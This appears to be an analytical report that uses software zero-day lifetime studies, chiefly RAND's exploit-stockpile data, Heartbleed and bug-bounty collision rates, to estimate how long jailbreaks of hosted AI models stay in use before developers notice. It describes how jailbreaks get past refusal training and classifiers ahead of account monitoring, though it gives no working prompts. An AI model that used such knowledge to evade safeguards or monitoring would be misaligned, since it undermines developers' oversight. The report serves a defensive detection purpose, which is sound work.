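# Software zero-day lifetimes as a guide to how long jailbreaks go undetected

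## What is being estimated, and from which dates

A zero-day vulnerability is a software security flaw that has no available fix, often because the vendor (the company or project that maintains the software) does not know about it. The name refers to the number of days the vendor has known about the flaw. An exploit is working code, or a procedure, that uses a vulnerability to make the system do something it should prevent, such as running an attacker's program. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study from the American research organisation RAND, points out that not every vulnerability is useful to an attacker.

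A jailbreak, the nearest equivalent for an AI model, is an input or procedure that gets the model to give help its safeguards should block, such as writing malware. Some jailbreaks are a single exact prompt, while others are techniques that can be used to write many different prompts. A technique that works on most requests in a prohibited area is called a universal jailbreak.

Most of what follows concerns hosted models, which run on the developer's servers and answer messages that customers send in. These models usually have several layers of safeguards. Refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests. Classifiers are separate programs that read the request, the answer or both, and block what looks prohibited. Account monitoring looks across many conversations for customers whose pattern of use suggests harm, and can lead to a ban. A jailbreak must get past the refusal training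 and the classifiers to produce any prohibited output, but it can produce a good deal before account monitoring detects it.

When a developer finds a working jailbreak, it has to block it and also learn how long people had been using it, to judge how many months of conversations to search and how many customers may already have the help they were after. The average length of that time also helps estimate how many jailbreaks are in use that nobody has noticed yet. If new ones come into harmful use at a steady rate, the number in use and unnoticed at any moment equals that rate multiplied by the average time each goes unnoticed. Two new jailbreaks a month, each unnoticed for five months on average, means about ten in use at any moment. If the average were instead roughly seven years, which RAND found to be the average life of a privately held exploit, there would be about 168.

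A developer can sometimes find out when a jailbreak was first used by searching its own logs. An exact prompt is easy to search for if the old conversations still exist. A technique that can be worded in many ways is much harder to trace, and a search may miss early uses without any sign that it has. Direct figures on jailbreaks are therefore scarce. Software security has a longer record of measuring how long flaws stay hidden, which makes its figures a tempting substitute. Few published works compare the two directly, and calculations without a named source, like the one about the ten jailbreaks, were done for this report.

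### Two timelines and four intervals

Dates are the easiest thing to get wrong when using software zero-day lifetimes to estimate how long jailbreaks go undetected. The same flaw has several possible lifetimes, depending on which start and end dates are used.

| Software flaw | Jailbreak of a hosted model |
|---|---|
| The flaw enters the code | The developer releases the model |
| Someone finds the flaw and keeps it private | Someone finds the technique |
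| An attacker first uses it | Someone first uses it for harm |
| The vendor learns of it | The developer notices it |
| The public learns of it | No fixed place: the technique may circulate openly from the first day, or never |
| The vendor releases a fix | The developer blocks it |

Events usually follow this order, but vendors sometimes find flaws in their own software before any attacker does, and some flaws become public before a fix is ready.

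Software studies measure four periods in a flaw's history. Age in the code runs from the flaw's introduction to its fix. Private lifetime, which RAND measured, starts when someone discovers the flaw and keeps it secret, and ends when the flaw becomes publicly known. Undetected use runs from the first harmful use until the vendor or developer notices. Time to fix runs from when the vendor learns of the flaw until the fix is released.

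Only the duration of undetected use answers the developer's question. A flaw's age in the code includes the time before anyone knew of it, when nobody could have used it. Time to fix begins when undetected use ends, so it gives no information about how long that use lasted. Private lifetime comes closer and is easy to mistake for undetected use. A party that holds a flaw secretly cannot have used it before finding it, so for that party private lifetime is an upper limit on undetected use, as long as the vendor hears of the flaw no later than the public does. The limit can be far too high, because a secret exploit may sit unused. One exploit-development group told Ablon and Bogart that about half of its exploits stayed on the shelf, and people who write exploits for customers do not learn when, or whether, the customers use them. The limit can also be too low for the flaw as a whole, because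 someone else may have found it earlier and already be using it.

The gap between finding a jailbreak and using it is probably short, because there is no code to build and whoever has the technique can just send the text. The model's release date also limits how long a jailbreak can have been in use. One that works only on a model released three months ago has been used for at most three months. If the technique also worked on the developer's previous model, the limit has to be counted from that model's release.

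### Heartbleed, date by date

Heartbleed is a good practice case because its timeline is unusually well documented. It was a flaw in OpenSSL, a free software library that a large share of websites use to encrypt their connections. One feature lets a computer check that the other end is still connected by sending a short message and getting it back. The sender states the message's length, and the faulty code did not check that the stated length was correct. If the sender overstated it, the server also sent back whatever lay next in its memory, up to about 64 kilobytes at a time, which could include passwords or the server's secret keys.

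In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues date the faulty code to 31 December 2011 and its public release, in OpenSSL 1.0.1, to 14 March 2012. Neel Mehta of Google found the flaw on 21 March 2014, and Google repaired its own servers the same day. According to *How to Prevent the next Heartbleed*, he found it while reviewing the source code. Google told the OpenSSL team on 1 April, and the team published both the flaw and the fix on 7 April.

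In between, a Finnish security firm called Codenomicon independently found the same flaw. Durumeric and colleagues date this to 2 April, but the better date is 3 April, at about 09.30 Finnish time. That time comes from Eronen (2014), *OpenSSL 1.0.1 TLS/DTLS hearbeat information disclosure CVE-2014-0160*, a mailing-list message by an official at the Finnish agency that received Codenomicon's report five hours after the discovery. When Codenomicon found the flaw, it was still the evening of 2 April in California, which may fully explain the disagreement. Codenomicon's engineers came across the flaw while adding features to their testing tools, whereas Google found it by reading the code.

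Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) use Heartbleed in *Taking Stock* to introduce rediscovery, also called a collision, which is when a second party independently finds the same flaw. They write that the flaw lay dormant for three years before two parties found it within a few days of each other. But the dates show that it lay dormant for about two and a quarter years and that the discoveries were 13 days apart.

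That still looks like a remarkable coincidence, but part of it comes from how people count discoveries. The flaw became public 17 days after Google found it. Nobody could discover it independently after that, so any second finder after Google had to find it within those 17 days. Someone who found the flaw in 2012 and kept quiet would not appear in any timeline.

A study of undetected use would need to establish whether anyone exploited Heartbleed before it was announced. Durumeric and colleagues searched stored network traffic from three American research institutions and from a decoy server on Amazon's cloud. They found no attempt to exploit Heartbleed up to 7 April 2014, and the first attack they found came 21 hours and 29 minutes after the announcement. This is decent evidence against mass scanning during the periods they could check, but much weaker evidence against a careful attacker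 with a short list of targets. The only archive reaching back before November 2013, from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, covered roughly a fifth of the days between the vulnerable software's release and the announcement.

Other evidence points the opposite way but is inconclusive. EFF, an American digital-rights group, spoke to a man whose logs from November 2013 contained a heartbeat message with contradictory length fields, as used in the Heartbleed attack. EFF thought another report of early use might be a false positive caused by an innocent scanning tool. Bloomberg reported that the US National Security Agency had known of the flaw for at least two years, which the agency denied, according to the Illawarra Mercury's *Google selfish over Heartbleed security bug disclosure*.

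| Interval | Start | End | Length for Heartbleed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age in the code | 31 December 2011 | 7 April 2014 | 828 days |
| Private lifetime (from Google's find) | 21 March 2014 | 7 April 2014 | 17 days |
| Undetected use | Unknown | 1 April 2014 | Anywhere from 0 to about 748 days |
| Time to fix | 1 April 2014 | 7 April 2014 | 6 days |

The upper limit on undetected use is measured from the public release. If the November 2013 logs do show an attack, undetected use lasted at least four months. This interval, the one a jailbreak developer would want, is therefore the only one of the four without firm dates, even though the flaw is one of the most closely studied in the history of the internet.

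### How to average lives that have not ended

Studies of many flaws use the same methods that medical researchers use for patients. In a made-up example that illustrates most of the terms, ten jailbreaks come into harmful use on the same day. The developer notices six, after 2, 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16 weeks. An outside observer who knows about all ten stops watching at week 17, when the developer still hasn't noticed the other four.

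A survival curve plots the share still unnoticed against time. Here it starts at 100%, falls by ten points at each discovery and stands at 40% when observation ends. The half-life, or median life, is the time by which half of the group has been discovered, which is 13 weeks in this case.

The mean is harder to estimate. The six finished cases lasted 52 weeks in total, an average of just under 9 weeks, but that figure is much too low because it leaves out the four longest-lived jailbreaks. Statisticians call those four cases censored because their final lifetimes are unknown, but each has lasted at least 17 weeks, and an estimate can use that minimum. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, the slides for a conference talk on the RAND study, Ablon likewise says that a calculation of the average life of software flaws has to take into account those that are still alive.

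One way to do so is to estimate the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a still-undetected jailbreak is discovered. The ten jailbreaks were in use unnoticed for a total of 52 + (4 × 17) = 120 weeks, and six were discovered in that time, so the hazard is 6/120, or 5% a week. If the hazard *h* stays constant, the share still undetected after time *t* is e^(−*ht*), and the mean lifetime is 1/*h*, or 20 weeks, more than double the naive figure.

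With a constant hazard, the half-life is about 69% of the mean, or 14 weeks here, close to the 13 in the data. The mean is larger because a few very long lifetimes pull it up. Which number to use depends on the decision. A developer who searches the last 14 weeks of conversations would reach the first use of about half of such jailbreaks, while reaching the first use of nine in ten would take 46 weeks.

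This estimate assumes that cases still alive at the end of observation have the same prospects as the others had at that age, and that the hazard stays constant over the part of the curve nobody has observed. The mean life is the area under the whole survival curve, so if the curve has not reached zero, the mean depends partly on a guess about its tail. Ablon and Bogart had this problem with their exploits and used a constant hazard to extend the curve. The median needs no such guess once half of the cases have ended. If the hazard falls with age, because easily found cases end early and well-hidden ones remain, the true mean can be a good deal longer than a constant hazard implies.

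The observer in the example knew about all ten cases, but a developer tracking jailbreaks would have records of only the six it noticed, so it could compute only the misleading 9-week average. If the developer later replaces the model and the other four stop working, they never enter the records. This is incidental removal, in which an unrelated change ends a problem that no one had noticed. RAND could count its live cases because the group that held the exploits shared its list, but people using unnoticed jailbreaks don't give developers such a list.

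### What makes a reference class good

A reference class is a set of past cases whose frequencies are used to make estimates about a new case. Insurers use one when they price a young driver's policy based on the accidents of other young drivers. Software flaws are a reasonable reference class for jailbreaks to the extent that three things match.

The comparison has to use the same interval for software flaws and jailbreaks. Heartbleed's lifetime ranges from 6 to 828 days depending on which start and end dates are chosen, so using "the lifetime of a software flaw" without specifying the interval could produce an estimate that is off by a factor of more than a hundred.

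The causes that end the interval should also be similar. Google's reviewer and Codenomicon's engineers found Heartbleed by examining code that anyone could download, and neither needed to see an attack. A hosted model's developer can read the traffic, so it can discover a jailbreak by seeing it used. If discovery works differently, there is no particular reason to expect the same hazard rate, even when both studies measure the same interval.

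The cases are also unrepresentative. Heartbleed is famous because it was severe and because two parties found it at almost the same time, so it is a poor guide to ordinary flaws. A stockpile of exploits contains only what skilled people thought worth finding and keeping secret, and Ablon warns in the slides that the RAND results generalise only to similar datasets. The exploits in that stockpile are much more like a universal jailbreak that a capable group finds, keeps to itself and uses sparingly than like a prompt that someone copies from a forum.

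## A private stockpile of exploits followed over 14 years

The seven-year figure comes from the private records of one group of exploit developers, which Ablon and Bogart call BUSBY to hide its identity. Some of its researchers had worked for governments, and many of its products go to governments, so RAND treated the collection as a stand-in for what a well-equipped state might hold. The records covered 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016, but not another 20 to 30, mostly recent, that were too sensitive to include because of current operations.

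Researchers rarely get this kind of access. According to The Intercept (2017), earlier studies relied on manufactured data or on flaws submitted to bug bounties, which are payments companies offer outsiders for reporting flaws. People who look for flaws to report have little reason to keep one quiet for years, so bounty records provide very little evidence of how long a flaw lasts when its finder keeps it secret.

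### How RAND dated and classed the exploits

Three analysts spent a week going through BUSBY's code and documentation. They looked for up to three dates per exploit: its birth, when BUSBY found the flaw and decided it was worth building an exploit for; its maturity, when BUSBY had a fully working exploit; and its death, when an outsider made the flaw public.

The analysts usually did not have permission to test an exploit on current software, so they searched the web, vulnerability databases and mailing lists for any public trace of the flaw. Each analyst spent 30 to 45 minutes per flaw. They then sorted the exploits into seven classes.

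| Class | Exploits | Meaning | Role in the survival estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living | 66 | No public trace, and the flaw is in current software | Still alive |
| Immortal | 13 | No public trace, but the vendor no longer maintains the software, so no fix will come | Left out |
| Security patch | 69 | An outsider found the flaw, and an advisory or fix followed | Death |
| Publicly shared | 6 | An outsider described the flaw in public, but no advisory or fix followed | Death |
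| Killed by BUSBY | 8 | BUSBY disclosed the flaw itself | Left out |
| Code refactor | 21 | A rewrite removed the flaw from current versions, apparently without anyone noticing it | Left out |
| Uncertain | 24 | The analysts could not settle its status | Left out |

Others may have known about some of the flaws behind exploits that RAND counted as "living". An exploit kept that label if a vendor found the flaw and quietly fixed it, or if a rival group found it and said nothing. But RAND counted an exploit as dead if someone mentioned the flaw on a mailing list, even as an ordinary programming error.

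The 21 flaws in the code refactor class were removed incidentally. BUSBY knew that they had existed and were gone, while the vendors probably never knew either fact.

A typical exploit was ready to use for most of its private lifetime because it took little time to build. The median time from finding a flaw to a fully working exploit was 22 days. BUSBY finished 71% of its exploits within 31 days, and only 10% took more than 90 days, although the slowest took 955.

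### From 63 deaths to 6.9 years

The survival estimate uses only 127 of the 207 exploits. RAND left out 66 because of their class and 14 because they had no recorded birth date. Of the 127, 63 had died and 64 were still secret when data collection ended on 1 March 2016.

Those 64 are censored, like the four unnoticed jailbreaks in the earlier example, and RAND handled them in two ways. It first drew a survival curve by the Kaplan-Meier method, which recalculates the share still alive at each death, using only the exploits under observation at that age. An exploit that BUSBY found two years before the cut-off therefore helps to estimate survival in the first two years and then drops out.

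RAND's year-by-year table allows a rough calculation of survival. In their first year, 26 of the 127 exploits died and five reached the end of observation. If those five count for half a year each, the share surviving is 1 − 26/124.5, or 79%. Of the 96 that entered a second year, ten died and seven reached the end of observation, so 89% survived that year. Multiplying the two shares gives about 71% still secret after two years. Repeating this for each later year extends the curve, which falls to 75% at 1.51 years, 50% at 5.07 and 25% at 9.53.

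To estimate the mean lifetime, RAND fitted a constant hazard of 0.145 a year. The same table can be used to check this. If deaths and departures fall on average in the middle of each year, BUSBY held the 127 exploits in secret for a total of about 434 years. Dividing 63 deaths by 434 years gives 0.145 a year, which implies a mean lifetime of 6.9 years. RAND's exact figure is 2,521 days.

The 95% confidence interval for the average lifetime runs from 5.39 to 8.84 years. It reflects how precisely the average can be estimated from 63 deaths, but RAND wrongly states in its own summary that any given exploit is likely to live within that range. Individual lifetimes vary much more, since a quarter of the exploits were dead by about a year and a half and a quarter lasted more than nine and a half years.

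A constant hazard also predicts when the deaths should happen, so the prediction can be set against the curve.

| | Constant hazard of 1/6.9 a year | Observed survival curve |
|---|---|---|
| Dead within a year | 13.5% | 21% |
| A quarter dead by | 2.0 years | 1.5 years |
| Half dead by | 4.8 years | 5.1 years |
| Three quarters dead by | 9.6 years | 9.5 years |

The model fits well except in the first year, when RAND saw 26 deaths and a constant hazard implies about 16. Exploits that survived their first year died at about 11.5% a year, half the first-year rate of 23%. One plausible explanation is that the stockpile included some flaws that other people were about to find and others that were very well hidden.

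Ablon and Bogart judged the hazard to be close enough to constant, given how uncertain the estimates are at each age. That is defensible, but a model with one rate for the first year and a lower rate afterwards gives a mean of about 7.8 years instead of 6.9.

Both figures depend on guesses about old exploits. Assuming a constant hazard, about 1.6 of the 6.9 years comes from survival past ten years, an age that only one exploit in the data reached. Even the 9.53-year quartile is based on very little data. Three exploits were still under observation at nine years, and the curve fell from 33% to 20% when one of them died. The early part of the curve is much better supported, and it is also more useful to a developer deciding how far back to search its logs.

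Twelve of the 14 exploits without birth dates were dead, so excluding them raised the estimated lifetime. Excluding the immortal and refactored exploits probably lowered it, because as far as anyone knows, nobody outside BUSBY ever found those flaws. Including them would have added years of secrecy without adding any deaths.

RAND also found no statistically significant difference in lifetime between types of flaw, platforms, open and closed source code, or classes of exploit. Open-source flaws had an estimated life of 6.5 years, and closed-source flaws 6.9. The clearest difference was between remote exploits, which need no prior access to the target and had an estimated life of 5.1 years, and local exploits, which do need access and had an estimated life of 7.6. This difference was still not significant when RAND regrouped the classes to test it (p = 0.068). The time BUSBY took to build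 an exploit did not predict its life either.

This is weak evidence that traits don't matter. With 63 deaths, even a comparison between two equal-sized groups would reliably detect only about a twofold difference in hazard, and RAND often split the exploits into five or more groups.

### Why the yearly collision rate looks so low

The study's other well-known result is that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of a stockpile within a year. This is hard to reconcile with a mean life of 6.9 years, which implies a yearly share of 1 − e^(−1/6.9), or 13.5%. Both figures come from BUSBY's records, so the difference must come from how they were calculated.

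Ablon and Bogart imagined an owner who checks the stockpile at regular intervals and throws out any exploits that have become public. They divided the 14 years into equal windows, calculated the percentage of the stockpile that became public during each one, and removed those exploits before moving on to the next. The published rate is the median across all the windows, which is 5.76% for 365-day windows and 0.87% for 90-day windows. If the whole 14 years is a single window, the owner never throws anything out, and the rate is 40%.

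RAND's yearly percentages are detailed enough to recover the counts behind them. Counting each exploit once for every year it was in the stockpile gives 1,107 entries over 14 yearly windows, of which 71, or 6.4%, were deaths. Using the median therefore explains only a little of the gap.

Most of the difference comes from RAND's denominator. Of the 1,107 entries, 488 belonged to exploits in the immortal, code refactor and uncertain classes, which could not be counted as deaths. The survival estimate leaves these out. Without them, the rate is 71 out of 619, or 11.5%. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from exploits that BUSBY added partway through a year, because this method counts them as at risk for the whole year.

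The published 90-day rate is also only a quarter of the roughly 3.5% that a constant hazard would imply. The published rate is a median, and exploits died so rarely that many short windows had few deaths or none, which lowers it. The median for 30-day windows is zero, even though exploits did die in some months.

The count of deaths also appears to include vulnerabilities that BUSBY disclosed itself, which are not collisions. The median for yearly windows is 4.52% if only security patches are counted. The 14-year figure has the same problem. It matches the 83 dead exploits out of 207, including eight that BUSBY disclosed, and would be 36% without them.

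So the 5.7% yearly rate describes a mixed stockpile, in which many exploits are old and some target software that nobody maintains. It is a poor guide to a newly found flaw, which has a 21% chance of death in its first year according to the survival table. Press coverage blurred this distinction. Motherboard's headline, *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, fits the yearly rate but is hard to reconcile with the 36% of BUSBY's exploits whose flaws an outsider had made public by 2016.

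In *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, an article for the national-security site Lawfare, Clary (2017) likewise put the risk of independent discovery within a year at 5.7%. The US government uses the Vulnerability Equities Process (VEP) to decide whether to disclose the flaws it holds. Clary took the low rate as a sign that prompt disclosure brings relatively little benefit. A first-year rate of 21% for new finds makes that argument much weaker.

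### What the seven years can and cannot show

The 6.9 years is a private lifetime, measured from BUSBY's discovery rather than from the first attack. The Intercept described the database as holding exploits in active use in hacking operations, but RAND's evidence doesn't establish that for each exploit. Developers disagree on how many exploits reach customers, with one team putting the share at 99% and another at about half.

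The end date is also inexact. A vendor usually learns of a flaw before the public does, so measuring to the public date includes some of the time the vendor took to fix it. The extra time may matter little for a seven-year lifetime, but it could matter a great deal for exploits that lasted only months.

Clary's main criticism also concerns the end date. People who oppose government stockpiles worry that a foreign intelligence service will find the same flaw and keep it secret, but RAND measured how often flaws became public. Clary thinks this proxy may overstate the risk, because American and foreign agencies may search in very different places. Ablon and Bogart concede that the proxy rests on a weak assumption and say that the true overlap between secret groups could be higher or lower. In later conference slides, they say that comparing several private collections would be ideal.

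The criticism matters less for jailbreaks than for stockpiling policy. A model's developer wants to know when it would have noticed a jailbreak, and the date a software flaw becomes public is a reasonable, if late, proxy for when the vendor noticed it. The proxy doesn't show whether anyone else secretly knew about the flaw.

Clary also points out that the study leaves out theft. In the Shadow Brokers and WikiLeaks incidents, outsiders obtained hacking tools without rediscovering the vulnerabilities. A stolen exploit can come into wider use while its original owner still thinks it is secret.

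RAND had no data on why each exploit died, so it asked vulnerability researchers. They said that most of their exploits died because vendors changed the code, and that rediscovery by someone auditing the code was less common. None believed that a customer's use of an exploit had exposed it, although they were in a poor position to know. BUSBY's records do not fit this account well, since 75 of its exploits died because outsiders disclosed the flaw and only 21 because the code was rewritten. But neither source suggests that vendors were finding these flaws by watching attacks, and being able to do so is the main advantage that the developer of a hosted model has.

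BUSBY and its customers also had strong reasons to keep quiet. Buyers usually demand exclusive access, and an exploit loses much of its value once the flaw is public. Experienced developers told RAND that even a hint about which software contains a flaw can let a competitor find it. Some sellers have a mild interest in their exploits expiring. One team said it preferred its exploits to stop working after about 18 months, through changes to the code, so that customers would come back for new ones, but it still did not want anyone else to find the flaws.

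The data come from a single group, and its exploits are not fully independent. One analyst built three exploits that used the same flaw. Another 24 exploits used flaws very close in the code to ones that had been disclosed separately, and more than half of those 24 died. When a flaw becomes known, many researchers tend to search the surrounding code, so deaths can come in clusters. In the yearly counts, a single year accounts for 16 of the 71. The published confidence interval treats the exploits as independent, so it is probably too narrow. It also doesn't account for the possibility that another group's exploits might have quite different lifetimes.

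Better data have been slow to arrive. RAND studied the lifetimes of zero-day exploits again in later work on cyber weapons for the US Marine Corps, and found that open sources were limited in both number and quality.

### The exploits that BUSBY bought

Nine of the 207 exploits used a flaw that BUSBY had bought from an outside researcher. Code rewrites removed two, and the other seven died at an average age of 521 days, or 1.4 years. The 6.9-year estimate excludes these seven because BUSBY did not know when the sellers had found the flaws, so the estimate covers only flaws that BUSBY found itself.

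Comparing 1.4 years directly with 6.9 exaggerates the difference, because the first figure averages only completed lifetimes, while the second also accounts for exploits still alive. Of the 127 exploits in the main estimate, those that died lasted about 2.3 years on average.

The stronger evidence is that all seven died. Five of them were bought in 2014 or later, at most 26 months before RAND stopped counting. About 30% of BUSBY's own finds died within 26 months. If the same rate had applied to the purchases, the chance of all five dying in that time would have been roughly one in 400.

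Missing data could also explain this. RAND's data lacked 20 to 30 exploits, most of them recent, because of current operations, so many were presumably still alive. If some relied on purchased flaws, the data would underrepresent purchases that lasted.

If the difference is real, the obvious reason is that other people knew about the purchased flaws, and each of them could reveal the secret. The seller still knew about the flaw after the sale, and may have sold it to others or told colleagues. One research team told RAND that brokers had resold its exploits to several parties and that, in another case, a broker had passed one to its own partners.

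The purchased exploits may have had short lives for other reasons too. BUSBY sometimes bought a flaw to complete an exploit that needed several, and the life of such an exploit ends when an outsider finds any one of them. Sellers may also have been most willing to sell flaws that they expected others to find soon. However, the 1.4-year figure understates how old the secrets were when they ended, because RAND had no discovery dates for these purchases and counted from the date when BUSBY had a working exploit.

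Seven cases are too few for a precise estimate, but they are the study's closest equivalent to a shared secret. For a jailbreak that passes between even a few people, 1.4 years is therefore a more sensible starting point than 6.9. Even 1.4 years is probably far too long for a prompt on a public forum, because few people knew about BUSBY's purchases and they generally had money to lose by talking.

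## Duplicate reports as a measure of independent discovery

Few outsiders see a private stockpile, but vendors keep records of the flaws that people report to them. A collision rate is the share of reported flaws that two or more parties reported independently. Researchers started counting duplicates because of a dispute about whether looking for flaws does any good.

### Is a flaw worth reporting?

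*Is finding security holes a good idea?* (Rescorla, 2004) considers a researcher who finds a flaw and can either report it or keep quiet. Reporting leads to a public fix, which also reveals the flaw to attackers, who can use it for months against people who are slow to install the fix. Keeping quiet does no harm unless an attacker finds the same flaw. In that case, a period of private exploitation, when only the attacker and perhaps some associates know about the flaw, is followed by the same public exploitation that a report would have caused.

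If *p* is the chance that an attacker rediscovers the flaw, reporting it reduces the expected damage only when

*p* × (private damage + public damage) > public damage

This condition is hard to meet. *p* has to be above 50% if private exploitation does as much damage as public exploitation, and above 91% if it does a tenth as much.

Rescorla estimated *p* from how quickly the supply of undiscovered flaws was shrinking. He assumed that people find flaws in random order, so the chance that anyone finds a particular flaw during the software's life is the number found divided by the number that exist. If the supply is running low, fewer flaws should turn up as a program ages. Rescorla looked for this decline in ICAT, a public database of flaws, and found little sign of it. Even an analysis that he knew exaggerated the decline implied that finding half of the flaws takes about 2.5 years. The data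 were also consistent with no decline, which would make the supply practically endless and *p* close to zero.

Rescorla also considered the case where someone eventually rediscovers every flaw. Keeping quiet still postpones the damage, and economists usually give future harm less weight than present harm. In his model, with a discount rate of 3% a year, reporting is better only if discovery by an attacker does at least 12% more damage than discovery by a well-meaning researcher. He doubted that it does, because heavy use of a flaw should alert system administrators. He mentioned an estimate that an average of about a month passes between an attacker's discovery and public disclosure, but said that no good data exist. That interval is roughly the period of undetected use, and the estimate is about 80 times shorter than RAND's 6.9 years.

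The weakest assumption is that people find flaws in random order, as Rescorla partly recognised. He conceded that people occasionally rediscover flaws, probably because some are obvious. He also conceded that if searchers tended to find flaws in the same order, someone else would soon find a flaw that a researcher had kept quiet.

### Fourteen flaws in Microsoft's bulletins

A year later, Ozment, in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, looked for actual cases of independent discovery. Microsoft's security bulletins for 2002 to 2004 described 288 flaws and credited reporters for 182 of them. Fourteen of those, or 7.7%, had two or three independent reporters. Ozment checked their independence by reading the reporters' announcements or writing to them.

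The method can only detect rediscoveries between the first report and the public fix, a period called the rediscovery window. After the fix, a second finder has little reason to report the flaw and no easy way to prove the find was independent. Microsoft usually produced a fix in less than three months, and it may not have credited every later reporter, so Ozment thought his count was probably too low.

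He could date the second report for only five of the 14 flaws. In three cases, it came about 6, 9 and 45 days after the first. In the other two, it came about 15 months and roughly two years later, and these counted as rediscoveries only because Microsoft took a year and a half or more to fix each flaw instead of the usual three months.

Ozment also suggested that searchers find the same flaws because they use similar tools and because the security-critical part of a program may be small. When someone discovers a new type of flaw, or a neglected kind of target, other people look for similar ones. Between August and October 2004, for example, researchers published 22 flaws in the graphics libraries of various operating systems. Many users may also find the most obvious flaws in a new product at the same time.

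All this is good evidence that *p* is not close to zero, but it doesn't show that reporting flaws passes Rescorla's own test. With *p* at 7.7%, private exploitation would have to do 12 times as much damage as public exploitation for it to pass. The chance of rediscovery over a flaw's whole life is surely higher than the chance within a few months, but we can't tell from Ozment's data how much higher.

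For some years, other estimates were in the same range. Herr and colleagues report that Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, in their 2013 study of bug bounties, found an average rate of 4.6% for Google's Chrome browser and had anecdotal evidence of a similar rate for Firefox. The bounty company HackerOne and academic researchers ran a simulation that gave 9% for immature software and under 1% for well-hardened software, but they never published a formal paper on it.

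### The 2,679 records

Herr and colleagues counted duplicates on a much larger scale. They took flaws from four open-source projects and calculated the share that at least two different parties had reported. A flaw with ten duplicates counts the same as a flaw with one.

| Software | Period | Flaws | With a duplicate | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
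| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

Chrome supplies two thirds of the records, so the overall rate mostly reflects Chrome. The sample includes only flaws that the projects rated high or critical, except for OpenSSL, where it also includes medium ones.

In a typical case, an outside researcher reported a Chrome flaw on 3 February 2011 and a Microsoft employee reported the same flaw on 14 February. Google also tries to find flaws before others do, using an automated system called ClusterFuzz that feeds junk data to Chrome until something crashes. A flaw that both ClusterFuzz and an outsider find counts as a rediscovery. This is reasonable because attackers can run similar tools, but it means that some rediscoveries involve one person and Google's own system rather than two people.

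The OpenSSL figure is the least reliable. The project's records credit only Google with Heartbleed, so the count omits the software's best-known case of independent discovery. Herr and colleagues had to infer the other cases from how the records joined finders' names, treating "&" as a sign of independent discovery and "and" as a sign of collaboration. OpenSSL's windows can also be short, perhaps only seven days, according to someone affiliated with the project.

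Android's duplicate rate, by contrast, may be high because many people were looking in the same place. In 2015 a security company announced serious flaws in Stagefright, the part of Android that handles media files, and other researchers then searched the same code. Several of the duplicates come from that episode, including reports of one flaw that researchers rediscovered twice.

The recorded rate of duplicate reports is too low where organisations don't log a second report of a flaw they already know about, as many don't, and too high where people submit the same flaw under several names to get paid more than once. Independence is also hard to establish, because researchers follow one another's work and learn where flaws are likely to be.

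### What changed between July and October 2017

These figures come from the October 2017 revision. Some writers still quote the July version, which had a serious mistake in the Chrome data. Herr and colleagues had relied on the "duplicate" label in Chrome's database, but many reports with that label were repeats from ClusterFuzz or from a person who had already reported the flaw. For the revision, they checked the duplicates by hand and kept only flaws in Chrome's stable release, the version most people use. They also filtered the Firefox records more strictly. Chrome's rate fell by about three percentage points, and Firefox's fell from 17.1% to 14.0%.

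The revision also drops a thought experiment that applied the July rates to an outside estimate of how many flaws the US National Security Agency holds. Herr and colleagues now say they cannot make a strong claim about the flaws an intelligence agency holds, because no public research shows how these differ from flaws reported to vendors. They were right to drop it, and anyone who uses the July paper to estimate how many of a government's secret flaws others will find is relying on a withdrawn calculation.

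### Less serious flaws collide more often

Bugcrowd, a company that runs bug bounties, gave Herr and colleagues its duplicate rates by severity. The rate was 16.9% for the most serious of its five tiers, 28.1% for the second and 25.8% for the third. The top tier's rate is probably lower because serious flaws are harder to find. However, the third tier's rate is slightly below the second's, and the period the figures cover isn't stated.

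Leaving out minor flaws therefore probably lowers the main results. That is the right choice for someone interested in dangerous flaws, but it makes 12.7% a poor estimate for flaws in general.

### Why the rates exceed RAND's

Herr and colleagues compared their results with RAND's rates of 5.76% a year and under 1% in 90 days, and found the gap striking. Much of it comes from how RAND calculated those rates. Of BUSBY's newly found flaws, 21% died in their first year, equivalent to about 6% in 90 days. The comparable three-month figures are 9.5% for Chrome, less than twice the BUSBY rate, and 20.2% for Android, a little over three times the BUSBY rate.

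The remaining difference is plausible because the two groups were looking for different kinds of flaws. Public bug hunters go after the same popular products, often with the same free tools, and bounties direct them towards the same targets. Those who report everything they find will report many flaws that are easy to find. BUSBY's researchers wanted flaws that would stay secret, so they had no reason to keep one that they expected someone else to find soon.

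The underlying gap is larger than these figures suggest, because duplicate reports stop once a bug is fixed, while RAND could follow an exploit for years. If vendors had left the reported Chrome and Android bugs unfixed for a year, they would have received more duplicates.

Duplicates are counted only after the first report, when undetected use has ended, but they still give indirect evidence of how long that use lasted. If a second party often reports the same flaw within a month of the first report, there is a fair chance that someone else had already found it in the month before that report.

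### From one month to one year

Herr and colleagues also measured how quickly the duplicates arrived.

| Time since the first report | Chrome | Android |
|---|---|---|
| One month | 6.9% | 13.9% |
| Three months | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| One year | 10.2% | 21.9% |

For both Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month. If 6.9% of the remaining Chrome flaws were rediscovered each month, the share after a year would be 1 − (1 − 0.069)^12, or about 58%. The same calculation for Android gives 83%. The recorded shares are only 10.2% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android.

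The slowdown has two explanations, with very different implications. One is that some flaws are easier to find than others. Suppose that 10% of flaws are easy, with a 60% chance of a second discovery each month, and the other 90% are hard, with a 1% chance. The rate in the first month is 6% + 0.9% = 6.9%, the same as for Chrome. Within a few months, almost all the easy flaws have been found a second time, leaving the hard ones. After a year the total is about 20%, far below the 58% that a constant monthly rate of 6.9% would give, even though no individual flaw became harder to find.

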